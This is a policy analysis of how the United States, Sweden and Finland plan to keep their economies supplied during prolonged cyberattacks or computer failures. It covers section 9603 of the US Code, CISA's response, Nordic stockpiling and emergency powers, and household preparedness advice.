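Three months before the date change, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1999) described the year 2000 work as a major test of the country's ability to protect its essential computer systems. It added that protecting them continuously against hostile attacks would involve a much broader set of problems.

Organisations knew the date of the year 2000 problem in advance, so they could cancel leave, staff command centres and rehearse for one weekend. Major banks and exchanges used that weekend to test their connections before opening for business. An attacker, however, can choose a night when few people are at work, and can wait until the extra staff have gone home.

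Once programmers had corrected a date calculation, it also normally stayed correct, and they could publish the fix for others to copy. An attacker, however, can study a published fix, look for organisations that haven't installed it, and try another route into those that have. Attackers may also target the backup. Setting a clock back could postpone a date error, but it would not stop someone who already controlled the computer.

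The new year did not test most fallbacks on a large scale. Medicare's contractors could send diskettes because the post, the roads and the bank's other systems were working. Guam processed welfare claims by hand, but no large country had to distribute its food or run its banks by hand. The United States learned a great deal about finding and repairing weaknesses in advance, but much less about how many clerks it would need if the repairs failed, or how long they could keep working.

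The lists of important systems remained useful. Before this work, the Defense Department had not known how many mission-critical systems it had. But organisations must keep updating such lists as their software changes. GAO's officials accepted this, but there was disagreement about how to fund security work. Koskinen thought agencies could include security in their ordinary budgets because the work would never end. The chair of the federal subcommittee on infrastructure protection expected serious problems without extra funding like the $3.35 billion that Congress had approved for year 2000 work.

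## What became of the US plan for continuity of the economy?

Congress returned to the subject of widespread computer failure twenty years after the date change. The 2019 defence act had created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to find a strategy against serious cyberattacks. In March 2020 the commission reported that officials had long planned how to keep the government running in a disaster but had no equivalent plan for restarting the economy (Cyberspace Solarium Commission, 2020). One of its 82 recommendations, number 3.2, asked Congress to order this planning.

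Congress passed a law in January 2021 requiring a plan for continuity of the economy. In August 2023 it received a 29-page report arguing that existing plans were enough. No plan of the kind the law describes seems to have followed.

### Recovery and deterrence

The commission wanted planners to concentrate on national systems, such as bulk power, payments between banks, cloud computing, pipelines and long-distance freight. Existing disaster plans can often handle a local failure, but if payments between banks stop, every town is affected at once. Planners would decide in advance which systems to restart first, which data needed a protected copy, and where separate analogue equipment would be worth its cost. They would also consider disconnecting some critical services from the internet and lending government money to companies whose collapse would bring down others.

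The plan's other purpose was to deter attacks. In the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Executive Summary* (2020), its chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, called the plan "a fundamental pillar of deterrence" and compared it with Cold War plans for the government to survive a nuclear strike. An enemy might attack the American economy to stop the country from mobilising for war, but it would have less to gain if it expected the economy to recover within days.

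The argument for deterrence is weaker than the argument for recovery. A recovery plan would be useful after any disaster, including a storm or a software fault. Deterrence works only on an attacker who weighs the benefits and drawbacks of attacking, knows the plan exists and believes it would work, so a plan nobody has rehearsed would probably deter very little.

### The 19 elements of section 9603

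Congress put most of the proposal into section 9603 of the defence act for fiscal year 2021, now the section of the U.S. Code titled *Continuity of the economy plan*. The section requires the president to plan for any cyberattack or other disaster, natural or human-caused, that severely damages economic activity. The plan must be consistent with a free market and respect private property, which seems to leave less room for the price freezes and seizures in the Cold War plans.

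The table lists what the plan must do and marks the elements about priorities for restoration, protected data and manual operation.

| Element | What the plan must do | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A | Examine how goods and services the country relies on would reach people during the event | |
| B | Identify economic functions whose failure would badly harm security, the economy, defence or public health | |
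| C | Identify the distribution systems to keep running first, including power, wholesale payments, communications, pipelines and the transport of food and medical supplies | Priorities |
| D | Identify functions whose failure would cause catastrophic losses, destroy public confidence or endanger many lives | |
| E | Identify functions that response, recovery and mobilisation depend on | Priorities |
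| F | Adopt the methods of existing plans for continuity of government, as far as practicable | |
| G | Identify vital industrial control networks, and protect them with parallel services, stand-alone analogue services or stronger security | Manual operation |
| H | Identify sectors that would need protected, verified and uncorrupted data to recover quickly | Protected data |
| I | List the materials and goods that vital functions need | |
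| J | Analyse how to diversify the supply of those items | |
| K | Recommend whether to hold reserves of them, and how to track the stock | |
| L | Identify ways to deliver them quickly when distribution is disrupted | |
| M | Give guidance on who should receive them first | Priorities |
| N | Consider government credit or other financial support for key participants in the economy | |
| O | Give guidance on which employees should keep working if travel or remote work is limited | Priorities |
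| P | Identify sectors that national defence depends on | |
| Q | Determine whether the homeland security secretary, the defence secretary and the National Guard have enough authority to help | |
| R | Review the authority and capability of other agencies | |
| S | Consider anything else that would make the economy more resilient | |

The commission had warned that most people could not rely on government help after such an attack, and it wanted agencies to do more to prepare them. Congress did not include public preparedness among the plan's required elements, so a president could meet every requirement without advising households on what supplies to keep.

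The elements on data, manual operation and payments are also narrower than they look. Element H calls for a list of sectors that need protected data but does not require anyone to make protected copies. Element G covers networks that control machinery, such as pumps and turbines, but not a supermarket's ordering system. Analogue equipment is only one of its three options. Element C includes wholesale payments, which pass between banks, but does not mention card payments in shops.

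The president must also tell Congress what changes to the law and money the plan would need, including money for exercises. The commission had asked for a first report within a year and yearly updates after that. Congress allowed two years for the first plan and up to three years between updates, and the section sets no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Two years, then seven months more

At the end of 2021 King and Gallagher told President Biden in a letter that they had "yet to see progress". They urged him to put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps companies and local governments defend essential systems, in charge. The commission's successor project, CSC 2.0 (2021), published the letter. The White House did give CISA the job, but only after nearly 15 months of the two years had passed, according to the Foundation for Defense of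 Democracies, a Washington research institute (FDD, 2022).

CISA's National Risk Management Center therefore had about nine months and, according to Harvey and Montgomery, very little money. In November 2022 Gallagher and Representative Andrew Garbarino wrote of their "immense concern" that no plan had appeared, as MeriTalk reported. The Center sent its report to the White House in January 2023, the month it was due. Other agencies then reviewed it, and Congress received it seven months later.

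### Was a new plan needed?

The Record's *Lawmaker slams White House refusal to create plan for economy* quotes CISA's main conclusion, that the requirements were "addressed through existing authorities, policies, plans, and frameworks". CISA added that a separate economic plan, with its own response frameworks, could cause confusion and overlap with existing government arrangements.

The worry about confusion is reasonable. Federal and state emergency managers already work under the National Response Framework, the government's general scheme for handling disasters. If a cyberattack closed a large port and a second plan put somebody else in charge, the port could receive two sets of orders. Harvey and Montgomery also want to use the existing frameworks, and they agree with CISA that the government already has most of the emergency powers it would need.

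However, CISA's own analysis casts doubt on its claim that existing plans already met the requirements. The entries below come from a table of gaps that Harvey and Montgomery adapted from CISA's report.

| Existing document or programme | Gap |
|---|---|
| National Response Framework | Does not focus on economic recovery, and officials usually use it for regional or smaller events |
| Presidential Policy Directive 8, on national preparedness | Does not specifically address economic recovery |
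| Community Lifelines, a federal list of basic services | Applies only when an incident seriously affects life and safety |
| National Essential Functions | Cover only the work of the federal executive branch |
| National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program | States take part voluntarily and inconsistently, and the full list is classified |
| Presidential Policy Directive 41, on cyber incidents | Officials have not tested it enough to know whether it would work on this scale |
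| Presidential Policy Directive 44, on domestic incidents | May not make clear which agency leads |

CISA also recommended further study of whether existing plans could cope when the failure of one sector disrupts others, but it made nobody responsible for closing the gaps. Harvey and Montgomery doubted that agencies would close them unprompted, because the government had promised to reissue its National Infrastructure Protection Plan by 2018 and still hadn't by September 2023.

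Mark Montgomery had an interest in defending the recommendation, because he had helped to produce it as the commission's executive director. FDD, which published his critique, had been working on "research and pilots and playbooks" since the law passed, as its moderator said in FDD's *Cyber Catastrophe Recovery* (2023). But the gaps in the table come from CISA, and they are hard to reconcile with the agency's conclusion that existing plans were enough.

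Garbarino and Tom Fanning, who chaired CISA's advisory committee, thought the White House had forced CISA into this answer. Garbarino blamed rival officials who each claimed to be in charge of cybersecurity. The White House and CISA did not respond to The Record's requests for comment.

### Who would be in charge

Harvey and Montgomery proposed that the president's homeland security advisor serve as national coordinator, with a senior business executive as industry liaison. A national manager in the Department of Homeland Security would write the plans and run exercises. Sectors such as energy and finance would each have a liaison from industry and a manager from government, and a joint committee would connect their work.

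If card networks and cash machines failed across several states, the finance liaison would report how many people had lost access to their money, which is one of the proposed triggers for activating the plan. The coordinator would take this to the National Security Council, and the president would decide whether to activate the plan nationally. The liaisons could then become temporary federal employees and join the discussions about what to restore first. This would bring in people who know how the systems work, but it could also give an executive a say in whether their own company gets help before a competitor.

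The president would use emergency orders that lawyers had checked in advance. These need a physical signature, so Harvey and Montgomery want the president to carry them at all times, along with a guide to when to use each one. The Cold War banking regulation needed no signature after an attack because it took effect automatically.

They argue that such plans are useful only if people practise them. In October 2012, as Hurricane Sandy approached, the New York Stock Exchange had to choose between closing and using an electronic-only trading system it had never tested. It closed for two days. By contrast, White House exercises in the late 1990s helped officials learn how to shut American airspace quickly, as they did on 11 September 2001.

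Harvey and Montgomery's proposal mostly concerns who should make decisions. They accept that planners would still have to work out who gets scarce resources. Even if the White House had adopted every role they suggested, it would have needed to write the guidance that elements M and O require.

### An update that fell due in 2026

In September 2024, CSC 2.0 (2024) listed continuity-of-the-economy planning second among its priorities for the next administration and Congress. A year later, in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, Ma (2025) urged the Trump administration to revisit this planning, consult industry and clarify federal roles. Ma calls the 2023 document a plan but says it "largely dismissed" Congress's concerns.

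The law requires a new submission at least every three years. The next one was due in January 2026 if counted from the original deadline, or August 2026 if counted from the late delivery. No published update seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The president could have sent one to congressional committees privately, since the law does not require publication. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §322*, a 2026 copy of the law, still includes the requirement.

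Continuity of the economy was no longer among the project's top five recommendations in 2025. Several of those five aimed to restore what the government had recently cut. The administration had proposed reducing CISA's budget by nearly 17 per cent and its workforce by about a third, although a House committee approved a budget cut of only 5 per cent. In October 2026 CISA was still rebuilding after staffing cuts and had set a year-long schedule for reviewing its capabilities, according to *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

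The administration had also abolished the council that gave companies a legal framework for sharing sensitive information with the government. Ma reports that operators of essential systems then reduced contact with federal officials for fear that their data could become public. This is a serious problem because private companies provide nearly all the services that a plan would try to restore. Congress had also done nothing in the previous year to protect companies from lawsuits over actions taken on federal instructions in a cyber emergency. The 1961 regulation gave bank staff a form of this protection.

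The administration's new cyber strategy did not fill the gap either. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* describes it as a high-level outline, and the promised action plan apparently did not come out with the strategy.

Congress has remained interested in related problems. Akin's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* describes a bill that would require the Defense Department to hold a nationwide tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined emergency. It would test how well military bases and nearby civilian infrastructure could withstand severe weather or an attack, including cyberattacks on energy controls and traffic systems. The exercise could reveal weaknesses, but it is not a plan for the national economy. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony about AI-enabled cyber incidents given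 to two House subcommittees, Leiserson (2026) called for Congress to lead and to "shore up our institutions".

### From white to black

The government does have a plan for responding to cyberattacks, the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan. CISA published a draft update in December 2024, and public consultation closed in February 2025. Matthews still described the update as a draft in late November 2026, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

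The draft includes a scale for ranking incidents:

- **Level 0 (white):** unconfirmed or insignificant.
- **Level 1 (green):** unlikely to have wider consequences.
- **Level 2 (yellow):** could have wider consequences.
- **Level 3 (orange):** likely to have a measurable effect on areas such as public safety, national security or the economy.
- **Level 4 (red):** severe, with significant consequences expected.
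- **Level 5 (black):** an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives.

At the higher levels, a coordination group would bring federal agencies together. The FBI would investigate and counter the attackers, CISA would give victims technical help, and intelligence officials would analyse the threat.

Economic damage can raise an incident's level on this scale, but none of the roles Matthews describes covers economic recovery. If an attack stopped food distribution across several states, the FBI would pursue the attackers and CISA would help repair the computers, but somebody else would have to decide which towns received the remaining food. Ma adds that the draft did not make clear what federal, state and local governments and private companies should each do in a serious incident.

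The scale also ranks how bad the consequences are but doesn't separately measure how long they last. A one-day failure and a three-month failure could both be rated black, though they would need very different stocks and numbers of staff.

Money is another limit. The commission complained in 2020 that calling an incident "significant" gave federal agencies no extra powers or funds to help companies and local governments. It proposed a new emergency declaration that would release money from a recovery fund, and Ma says Congress enacted this in 2021. As the commission designed it, the fund would pay for more technical help and incident response but would not directly compensate or finance victims. For example, a wholesaler could get experts to rebuild its ordering system but no money to pay its drivers in the meantime.

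### Weeks to months in isolation

In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, guidance for critical infrastructure operators (American Hospital Association, 2026). It concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators.

According to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*, operators should assume that telephone networks, the internet, vendors and the services they depend on may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to the control systems. CISA also tells them to be ready to disconnect these systems from outside networks and keep working safely "for weeks to months", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

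A water company, for example, would list its critical customers, such as hospitals and military bases. It would then set a target for how much water to supply them and identify the equipment needed to meet it. Operators should also keep backups and records of how their systems work, and practise replacing equipment or running it by hand in case isolation fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* describes similar steps.

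"Weeks to months" is a planning assumption about how long operators may have to work alone, and it does not show that any particular company could do so. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance of the same name, *CI Fortify* (2025), is more precise. It encourages operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services.

Manual work may also break rules written for automated systems. A CISA advisory committee had already recommended a process for waiving sector regulations in a crisis, as well as exercises across several sectors based on conflict with another country (CISA, 2024). If officials agreed on a waiver in advance, the manager of a water plant would not have to choose between following a regulation and supplying water.

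CI Fortify's two goals, isolation and recovery, apply to each operator's own equipment. They do not provide a way to pay when banks are offline, share scarce goods among regions, or move food from warehouses to shops. A dairy could follow the guidance and keep its pasteurisers running for two months without the internet, but it would still need to find out which shops want milk, get fuel for its lorries and collect payment.

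## How do Sweden and Finland organise national preparedness?

Sweden and Finland have permanent organisations for keeping the whole economy supplied in a crisis or war, which is a much broader task than advising individual operators, as CI Fortify does. Sweden closed most of its Cold War system and began rebuilding it in 2015, while Finland kept its system running. Swedish planning is based on the danger of war and the legal duties of public bodies. The Finnish system also covers serious peacetime disruptions and relies more on a dedicated fund and on companies that take part voluntarily.

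### What heightened alert changes in Sweden

Swedish law defines total defence as the work of preparing the country for war. The 1992 Act on Total Defence and Heightened Alert sets two levels of heightened alert, roughly translated as "tightened" and "highest". Highest alert applies automatically if Sweden is at war. The government may also declare either level if Sweden is in danger of war, or if a war abroad has created extraordinary conditions.

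Under heightened alert, municipalities and regions must direct their staff and resources to their total defence tasks. Companies that have agreed to keep operating in wartime must do so. The government can also requisition property such as lorries under a separate law, and the state pays compensation.

These powers are poorly suited to a computer failure, because a criminal gang or a faulty software update could stop Sweden's data networks without any danger of war. The government would then have to rely mostly on ordinary law. In peacetime, Sweden follows the principle that whoever normally does a job also does it in a crisis. For example, a municipality that visits elderly people at home must keep visiting them when its scheduling software is down.

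### Ten sectors and 290 municipalities

In October 2022, the Swedish government gave about 60 agencies special preparedness duties and grouped most of them into ten sectors, each with a lead agency.

| Preparedness sector | Lead agency in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Economic security, such as pensions and benefits | Social Insurance Agency |
| Electronic communications and post | Post and Telecom Authority |
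| Energy | Energy Agency |
| Financial services | Financial Supervisory Authority |
| Basic data, such as the population register | Tax Agency |
| Health and social care | National Board of Health and Welfare |
| Food and drinking water | Food Agency |
| Order and security | Police Authority |
| Rescue services and protection of civilians | Civil Contingencies Agency |
| Transport | Transport Administration |

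A lead agency coordinates planning but does not command the other agencies in its sector. County administrative boards coordinate work in their own counties, and six of them also do so across larger civil defence areas.

On 1 January 2026 the Civil Contingencies Agency became the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency, a name that puts more weight on preparing for war. The agency supports the other bodies and gives the government an overall picture, but it has no general power to give orders to those bodies or to companies.

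Sweden's 290 municipalities and 21 regions do much of the practical work. They must analyse their risks and plan for extraordinary events. During such an event, a crisis committee can take over decisions from a municipality's other committees, so one small group can move staff from schools to elderly care. In October 2026 the government presented a bill on the basic preparedness of municipalities and regions for crisis and war, Regeringskansliet's *Kommuners och regioners grundläggande beredskap inför kris och krig* (2026), which describes their responsibilities as very extensive.

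A Swedish law from 1982 obliges companies to take part in total defence planning if the responsible authority asks them to. The law does not fund preparations such as a spare warehouse for a wholesaler or a second set of tills. The state normally needs a contract or a specific law to secure those.

### A crisis of at least three months

Swedish planners assume a security crisis in Europe that seriously disrupts society for at least three months, with Sweden at war for part of that time. This assumption, like CISA's "weeks to months", is not evidence of readiness.

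Sweden doesn't necessarily need 90 days' stock of every product to last 90 days, because it may still be able to make or import some of what it uses. Suppose the country uses 100 tonnes of a product a day and can still make or import 60 tonnes. It then needs a reserve of 90 × 40 = 3,600 tonnes, which is 36 days of normal use. If it can make or import only 20 tonnes a day, it needs 7,200 tonnes, or 72 days. The required stock therefore depends heavily on a guess about trade and production during the crisis.

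In December 2024 the Swedish parliament approved the total defence resolution for 2025 to 2030. It added about SEK 170 billion for military defence over the period and more than SEK 35 billion for civil defence. The civil defence money has to cover many areas, including health care, rescue services, water, food, energy and cybersecurity, so only part of it will pay for non-digital fallbacks.

### What Sweden took apart

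During the Cold War, Sweden stored food, fuel, medicines and industrial materials, and important companies had agreements with the state to continue production in wartime. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Swedish governments thought an invasion unlikely. Over the 1990s and early 2000s they sold most of the stocks, let the agreements lapse and largely stopped planning for civil defence. Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, which made it easier to believe that trade would cover any shortage.

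In December 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea, the Swedish government told agencies to resume total defence planning. Since then Sweden has set up the sectors and civil defence areas, begun to rebuild reserves and, for some occupations, brought back civil duty, a legal obligation to do civilian work in an emergency or war.

Parts of the old system would be of little use now even if Sweden had kept them. A 1985 agreement with a dairy would have assumed paper orders and local depots, while a dairy today may depend on software that a foreign company runs. Sweden has to refill its warehouses and also work out these dependencies again.

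### Finland's companies and pools

Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency traces its roots to the National Board of Economic Defence of the 1950s and, in spirit, to wartime economy committees of the 1920s, according to its *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*. It has only about a hundred staff. Heli Tammivuori, who heads its Network Cooperation Unit, says in Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness* that about 1,500 companies and organisations take part in the agency's network.

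Companies in the same trade form a pool, which operates under an agreement with the agency. The pool writes a general preparedness plan for its trade and helps members with their own plans. Pools belong to wider sectors, such as food or energy. Above them, the National Emergency Supply Council brings authorities, companies and organisations together to analyse threats and propose priorities. Its chair and at least half of its other members must come from business. In the 2025 report the chair was Topi Manner, chief executive of the telecoms operator Elisa. He brings expertise, but a national network failure would involve his company, which could create a conflict of interest over whose repairs come first.

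The Finnish government sets the overall goals. In October 2024, it told ministries to give more attention to military threats and hybrid threats, which are hostile acts short of open war (Statsrådet, 2024). It said society must be able to withstand digital disruptions by using substitute ways of working, backup systems and spare data connections. It also accepted that nobody can prepare for every risk.

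The decision lacks the legal force of a law, and it may need extra money that ministers would have to find in later budgets. In the National Emergency Supply Agency's *The new Government Decision on the Objectives of Security of Supply* (2024), Jaakko Pekki, the agency's director of operations, praised the decision's goals but asked for sufficient resources.

The Finnish parliament (Riksdagen, 2025) passed the Security of Supply Act, which provides the legal framework, in December 2025. The Act came into force on 1 April 2026 and turned the agency from a public body into a government agency. Each ministry is responsible for security of supply in its own field, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment coordinates the work. Companies must give the agency any information it needs for this work, even if it is confidential, free of charge and without undue delay. The agency can threaten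 a fine to enforce this.

EU law adds further obligations. Finnish ministries had until 17 July 2026 to designate the critical operators in their fields, according to Valtioneuvosto's *Yhteiskunnan häiriönsietokyvyn kannalta kriittisten toimijoiden määrittäminen valmistumassa* (2026).

The network had no separate sector for digital services until recently. After a study in August 2025 found that the organisation needed to examine links between sectors more closely, the agency decided to create a Digital Society Sector with four new pools. The pools were due to start work during 2026.

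### Three kinds of stock

Finland divides its reserves between the state and companies, and the rules for using them differ.

| Stock | Who keeps it | Who allows its use |
|---|---|---|
| State emergency stocks | The agency, often in privately owned warehouses | The full government in a state of emergency, the economic affairs ministry at other times, and the health ministry for medical supplies |
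| Compulsory stocks | Companies that must hold them by law, such as fuel and medicine importers | Authorities named in separate laws |
| Protective stocks | Companies that agree to store materials important for production | The economic affairs ministry in a widespread shortage, the agency in a temporary one |

A manufacturer might agree to keep a protective stock of an imported raw material. If a port closed and production was about to stop, the manufacturer could apply to use the stock. The permit must state how much the manufacturer may take and when it must replace it. The agency can contribute to exceptionally high storage costs. A company that uses the stock without permission has to repay the subsidy with interest.

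The agency can also pay companies to reserve production or other capacity for a crisis. Reserved capacity matters in a computer failure because much of what the country would need, such as repair crews or lorries, can't be stored for years. The arrangements can start in a serious disruption, without a state of emergency.

### A €2 billion fund with little cash

The National Emergency Supply Fund pays for the state stocks and related measures. It is outside the state budget and receives a fee that consumers pay through energy taxes.

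Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency had a balance sheet of €1.97 billion at the end of 2025, but most of the fund's assets are goods in storage. The fee brought in €36.4 million that year, while stockpiling alone cost €40 million. The agency says falling income and growing threats had led to persistent budget deficits, and that it had to give up some important measures.

The 2026 act raised the fee and shifted it from mainly fossil fuels to mainly electricity, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026). This should make income steadier as people burn less oil. The state budget now pays the agency's running costs, which the government has capped at the 2023 level.

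With the government's permission, the fund may also borrow up to €600 million, more than 16 times what the fee raised in 2025. The state must repay the loans if the fund can't. Any liquid assets above €150 million go to the state budget, so the fund can't build up a large cash reserve and would probably have to borrow during a crisis, when banks might be having trouble themselves.

### Paying other authorities' bills

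The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that the fund had paid for other authorities' work, including the salaries of officials at the National Cyber Security Centre. Some agencies had not set aside money even for critical functions, so the fund covered development projects, purchases and everyday expenses.

The auditors also questioned whether the fund should automatically support Virve, the authorities' radio network. They were concerned that the fund had a specific legal purpose and little spare cash, and that spending money on another agency's salaries left less for that purpose. Using the fund this way also hid the true cost of the agencies it supported from parliament.

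The auditors traced the problem partly to the way the government sets its goals. The 2024 decision lists priorities without costs and does not settle what to drop if money runs short. Ministries do not track what they spend on security of supply. Nobody knows how much companies spend on it either, although the auditors were sure the fund could not cover the amount.

The auditors were also concerned that the agency's chief executive had approved almost all its internal guidelines since 2020 and was responsible for both overall risk management and oversight of the companies the agency owned. They recommended separating these responsibilities more clearly and asked the ministry to define what the fund may pay for.

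The new act addresses part of this criticism. The agency may now give grants from the fund only if no other authority is legally responsible for doing so, and the grants must be time-limited. All ministries have seats on a new steering group that follows how the agency distributes money. The agency also published new internal control guidelines in spring 2026.

But the act, as parliament passed it, still lets the fund pay for the agency's programmes, "other investments" necessary for security of supply and the costs of crisis measures. Those categories are broad. The steering group discusses and monitors, while the director general still makes most of the agency's decisions. On 17 April 2026, little more than two weeks after the act took effect, parliament held a second reading of changes to the sections on the fund and its accounts, as Eduskunta's *Plenum 17.4.2026 kl. 13* (2026) records.

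### Two weeks without data communications

Suppose mobile data, broadband and the links between data centres fail throughout Sweden and Finland one Monday in February and stay down for two weeks. The power stays on, and at first nobody knows the cause.

In Sweden, the Post and Telecom Authority would work with telecom operators, which already have a voluntary national group for sharing information and repair resources. Municipalities would activate their crisis committees and send staff out to people they normally reach by phone. The Food Agency could bring wholesalers and shop chains together to discuss shortages. But if a wholesaler served only the shops nearest its warehouse, the agency would have no general power to order it to send lorries further north.

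The government could ask parliament for a new law. In April 2020, temporary pandemic powers came into force about a week and a half after the government introduced the bill. A law passed at that speed would arrive near the end of the outage, and officials would have to draft and distribute it without email. If investigators found on the fifth day that a foreign state had cut the networks to prepare for an attack, the government could declare heightened alert at once. It could then requisition lorries and hold companies to their wartime agreements.

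In Finland, the Ministry of Transport and Communications would lead the work on the networks, while the National Emergency Supply Agency would ask its pools what was running short. Staff would need to have already arranged where to meet or which radios to use, because a legal right to information would be of little help if nobody could send it. If fuel ran low, the economic affairs ministry could release state stocks without declaring an emergency. The agency could also use any transport or production capacity it had reserved by contract.

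If this was not enough, the government could declare a state of emergency together with the president. The University of Turku's *Reforming Emergency Practices in Finland* explains that the Emergency Powers Act has six grounds for this. Hybrid threats have been one of them since 2022. A hostile attack might qualify on that ground, and an accidental failure might qualify if it did enough damage to the economy. The government would then issue a decree listing the powers it wanted, and parliament would decide whether to keep all, some or none of them.

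The answers to the practical questions would be roughly as follows.

| | Sweden | Finland |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares an emergency? | The government, if there is war, danger of war or extraordinary conditions caused by war | The government with the president, on one of six grounds |
| Who can give companies orders before then? | Regulators, within ordinary law | Regulators, within ordinary law, and the supply agency when it needs information |
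| Who can do so afterwards? | Authorities using requisition and other wartime laws | Authorities using powers in the decree |
| Who pays at first? | Each public body and company, from its own budget | The same, with the fund paying for state stocks and crisis measures |
| Where would more money come from? | A decision by parliament | The fund's loans, or a decision by parliament |

Neither system guarantees that a shop will be paid for food it gives away or sales it fails to record. Company managers in both countries might therefore hesitate, as Saudi Aramco apparently did, even if supplies were nearby and officials were willing to help.

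### Which system has the stronger powers?

Finland has a clear advantage when systems fail and no enemy has been identified, because its government can seek extra powers without first establishing a danger of war. It can also release stocks and use capacity contracts earlier. Sweden's stricter threshold protects people and companies from a government that might exaggerate a crisis, but it could leave officials waiting for investigators to identify the attacker.

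Legal researcher Tuukka Brunila criticises Finland's broad emergency powers in the University of Turku article, objecting that parliament reviews the decree but has no formal role in declaring the emergency. A declaration can rally the public behind the government and make it hard for parliament to reject the decree. In 2020 the government declared an emergency on health and economic grounds but never used the economic powers. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee has also criticised the act for delegating too much legislative power and defining emergencies too broadly.

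In December 2025, an official committee proposed that the government declare an emergency only when it needs particular extra powers, and use milder powers before stronger ones. *Valmiuslaki MMM:n hallinnonalalla* (Ukkonen, 2026) outlines the draft, under which authorities could use extra powers only if their normal ones were not enough. Brunila welcomed the link to specific powers but wanted the government to consult parliament before declaring an emergency.

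Finland's government sent its bill to parliament on 5 November 2026, according to Teige (2026) in *Finland's Crisis Powers*. Three weeks later, Smeds (2026) reported in *LR*, the government of Åland, a self-governing and demilitarised Finnish island region, complained that Helsinki had ignored its earlier comments and had not agreed any of the parts about Åland with it. The dispute matters in practice because the two governments share responsibility for Åland's supplies and should settle who can give orders before an outage happens.

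### Money and willing companies

Sweden pays for civil defence mainly through the state budget, where parliament can see the amounts but may also cut them. Finland's separate fund gives its agency a more predictable income but gives parliament less control. The two countries' total spending cannot be compared fairly while Finnish ministries do not record what they spend for this purpose.

Sweden's municipalities and regions have long argued that new duties should come with full state funding. The government gives them grants for preparedness, but a small municipality may still have one official working on it alongside other tasks. In January 2024 the civil defence minister, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, told a national defence conference that the slow pace of rebuilding civil defence kept him awake at night, and urged officials and residents not to wait for further instructions.

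Finland is ahead in company participation, mainly because its pools have had decades to build contacts. Two of them, for sea and air transport, have operated for 20 years. But companies could lose interest. Tammivuori told Nordic Labour Journal that the voluntary work must benefit them enough to justify the resources. One member of parliament, quoted in Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 121/2025 rd* (2025), supported the new act but warned that the reform could make cooperation less smooth and weaken companies' motivation. The agency replies that its work will still depend on cooperation and that the new law defines more clearly how this is structured.

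Goodwill may also matter less in companies that make their important decisions abroad. The Finnish government noted in its 2024 decision that many critical companies are foreign-owned or multinational. A Finnish manager who has attended pool meetings for years may want to prioritise local hospitals, while the head office may want to restore its largest market first.

### How ready are they?

There is little public evidence of readiness in either country, partly because both keep details of stocks and weak points secret. Sweden's public documents describe duties and spending in detail, but a municipality can meet a duty to plan without showing that the plan works. Finland publishes more about its companies. Its agency surveys their commitment to preparedness and reports strong support, but this doesn't show that they could work without their computers.

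The most useful Finnish figures come from interviews about cybersecurity with companies critical to security of supply. A record 140 companies took part in the latest survey, and their capabilities were no better than in 2022. Juha Ilkka, who runs the agency's digital security programme, said this could be seen as regrettable because cybercrime had grown since then. The agency now hopes that better monitoring, more practice and stronger backup systems will help. Because the interviews assessed cybersecurity, they do not show how many of the 140 could still take orders and deliver goods in the second week of an outage.

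## What are households asked to do, and how many do it?

Even a country with good pools and committees needs a few days to start slower ways of working, so governments ask households to keep enough supplies at home to last until then.

### Three days or a week

In 2024 Sweden sent every household a printed brochure, *In case of crisis or war*, asking people to be able to manage on their own for at least a week. Britain, Finland, France, Ireland and the Netherlands ask for three days, according to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026). The European Union's preparedness strategy of March 2025 set a goal of at least 72 hours but left the list of what to store to later guidelines and national governments. In the United States, New Mexico State University repeats the federal advice to keep at least three days' water.

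The British column below comes from *Be ready for emergencies*, the checklist of the "Be Ready" campaign that the government launched on 22 October 2026.

| | Sweden | Finland | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | At least a week | Three days | Three days | At least three days |
| Water per person per day | At least 3 litres | Drinking water, plus clean containers for fetching more | 3 litres, for drinking only | One gallon (3.8 litres), for drinking and sanitation |
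| Food | Food that needs little or no cooking | Food the household normally eats | Food that needs no cooking or refrigeration | Non-perishable food |
| Heat | Warm clothes, blankets, another source of heat | Warm clothes and blankets | Blankets, sleeping bags, warm clothes | Sleeping bags or blankets |
| Radio | Battery, solar or wind-up | Battery | Battery or wind-up FM | Battery or hand-crank |
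| Medicine | Regular medicines, first aid | Regular medicines, iodine tablets | Essential medicines, first aid | Prescription medicines, first aid |
| Cash | SEK 1,000 per adult | Some | Notes and coins, no set sum | Some |

Most of these items are for a power cut. If computers fail but the power stays on, people can still boil water and heat their homes, and will mainly lack what they would have bought that week. Three days' food can run out before shops reopen. The Swedish chain Coop needed about a week to reopen all its shops in 2021, so a family would have needed about a week's food to wait for it instead of finding another shop that still worked.

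The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, describes SEK 1,000 in cash (roughly €90) as a benchmark for a week's essential purchases in its *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* (2026). If all of Sweden's more than eight million adults followed the advice, they would hold over SEK 8 billion between them. The bank also recommends two cards from different networks, a mobile payment service such as Swish, and a physical card with its PIN for people who normally pay by phone. It asks people to use cash regularly in normal times, because notes at home are of little use if shops and banks have stopped handling them.

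### A city of one million

Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said of "Be Ready" that "those who can follow this advice should follow this advice." He said the purpose was for people who can wait for help to leave more of it for those who can't.

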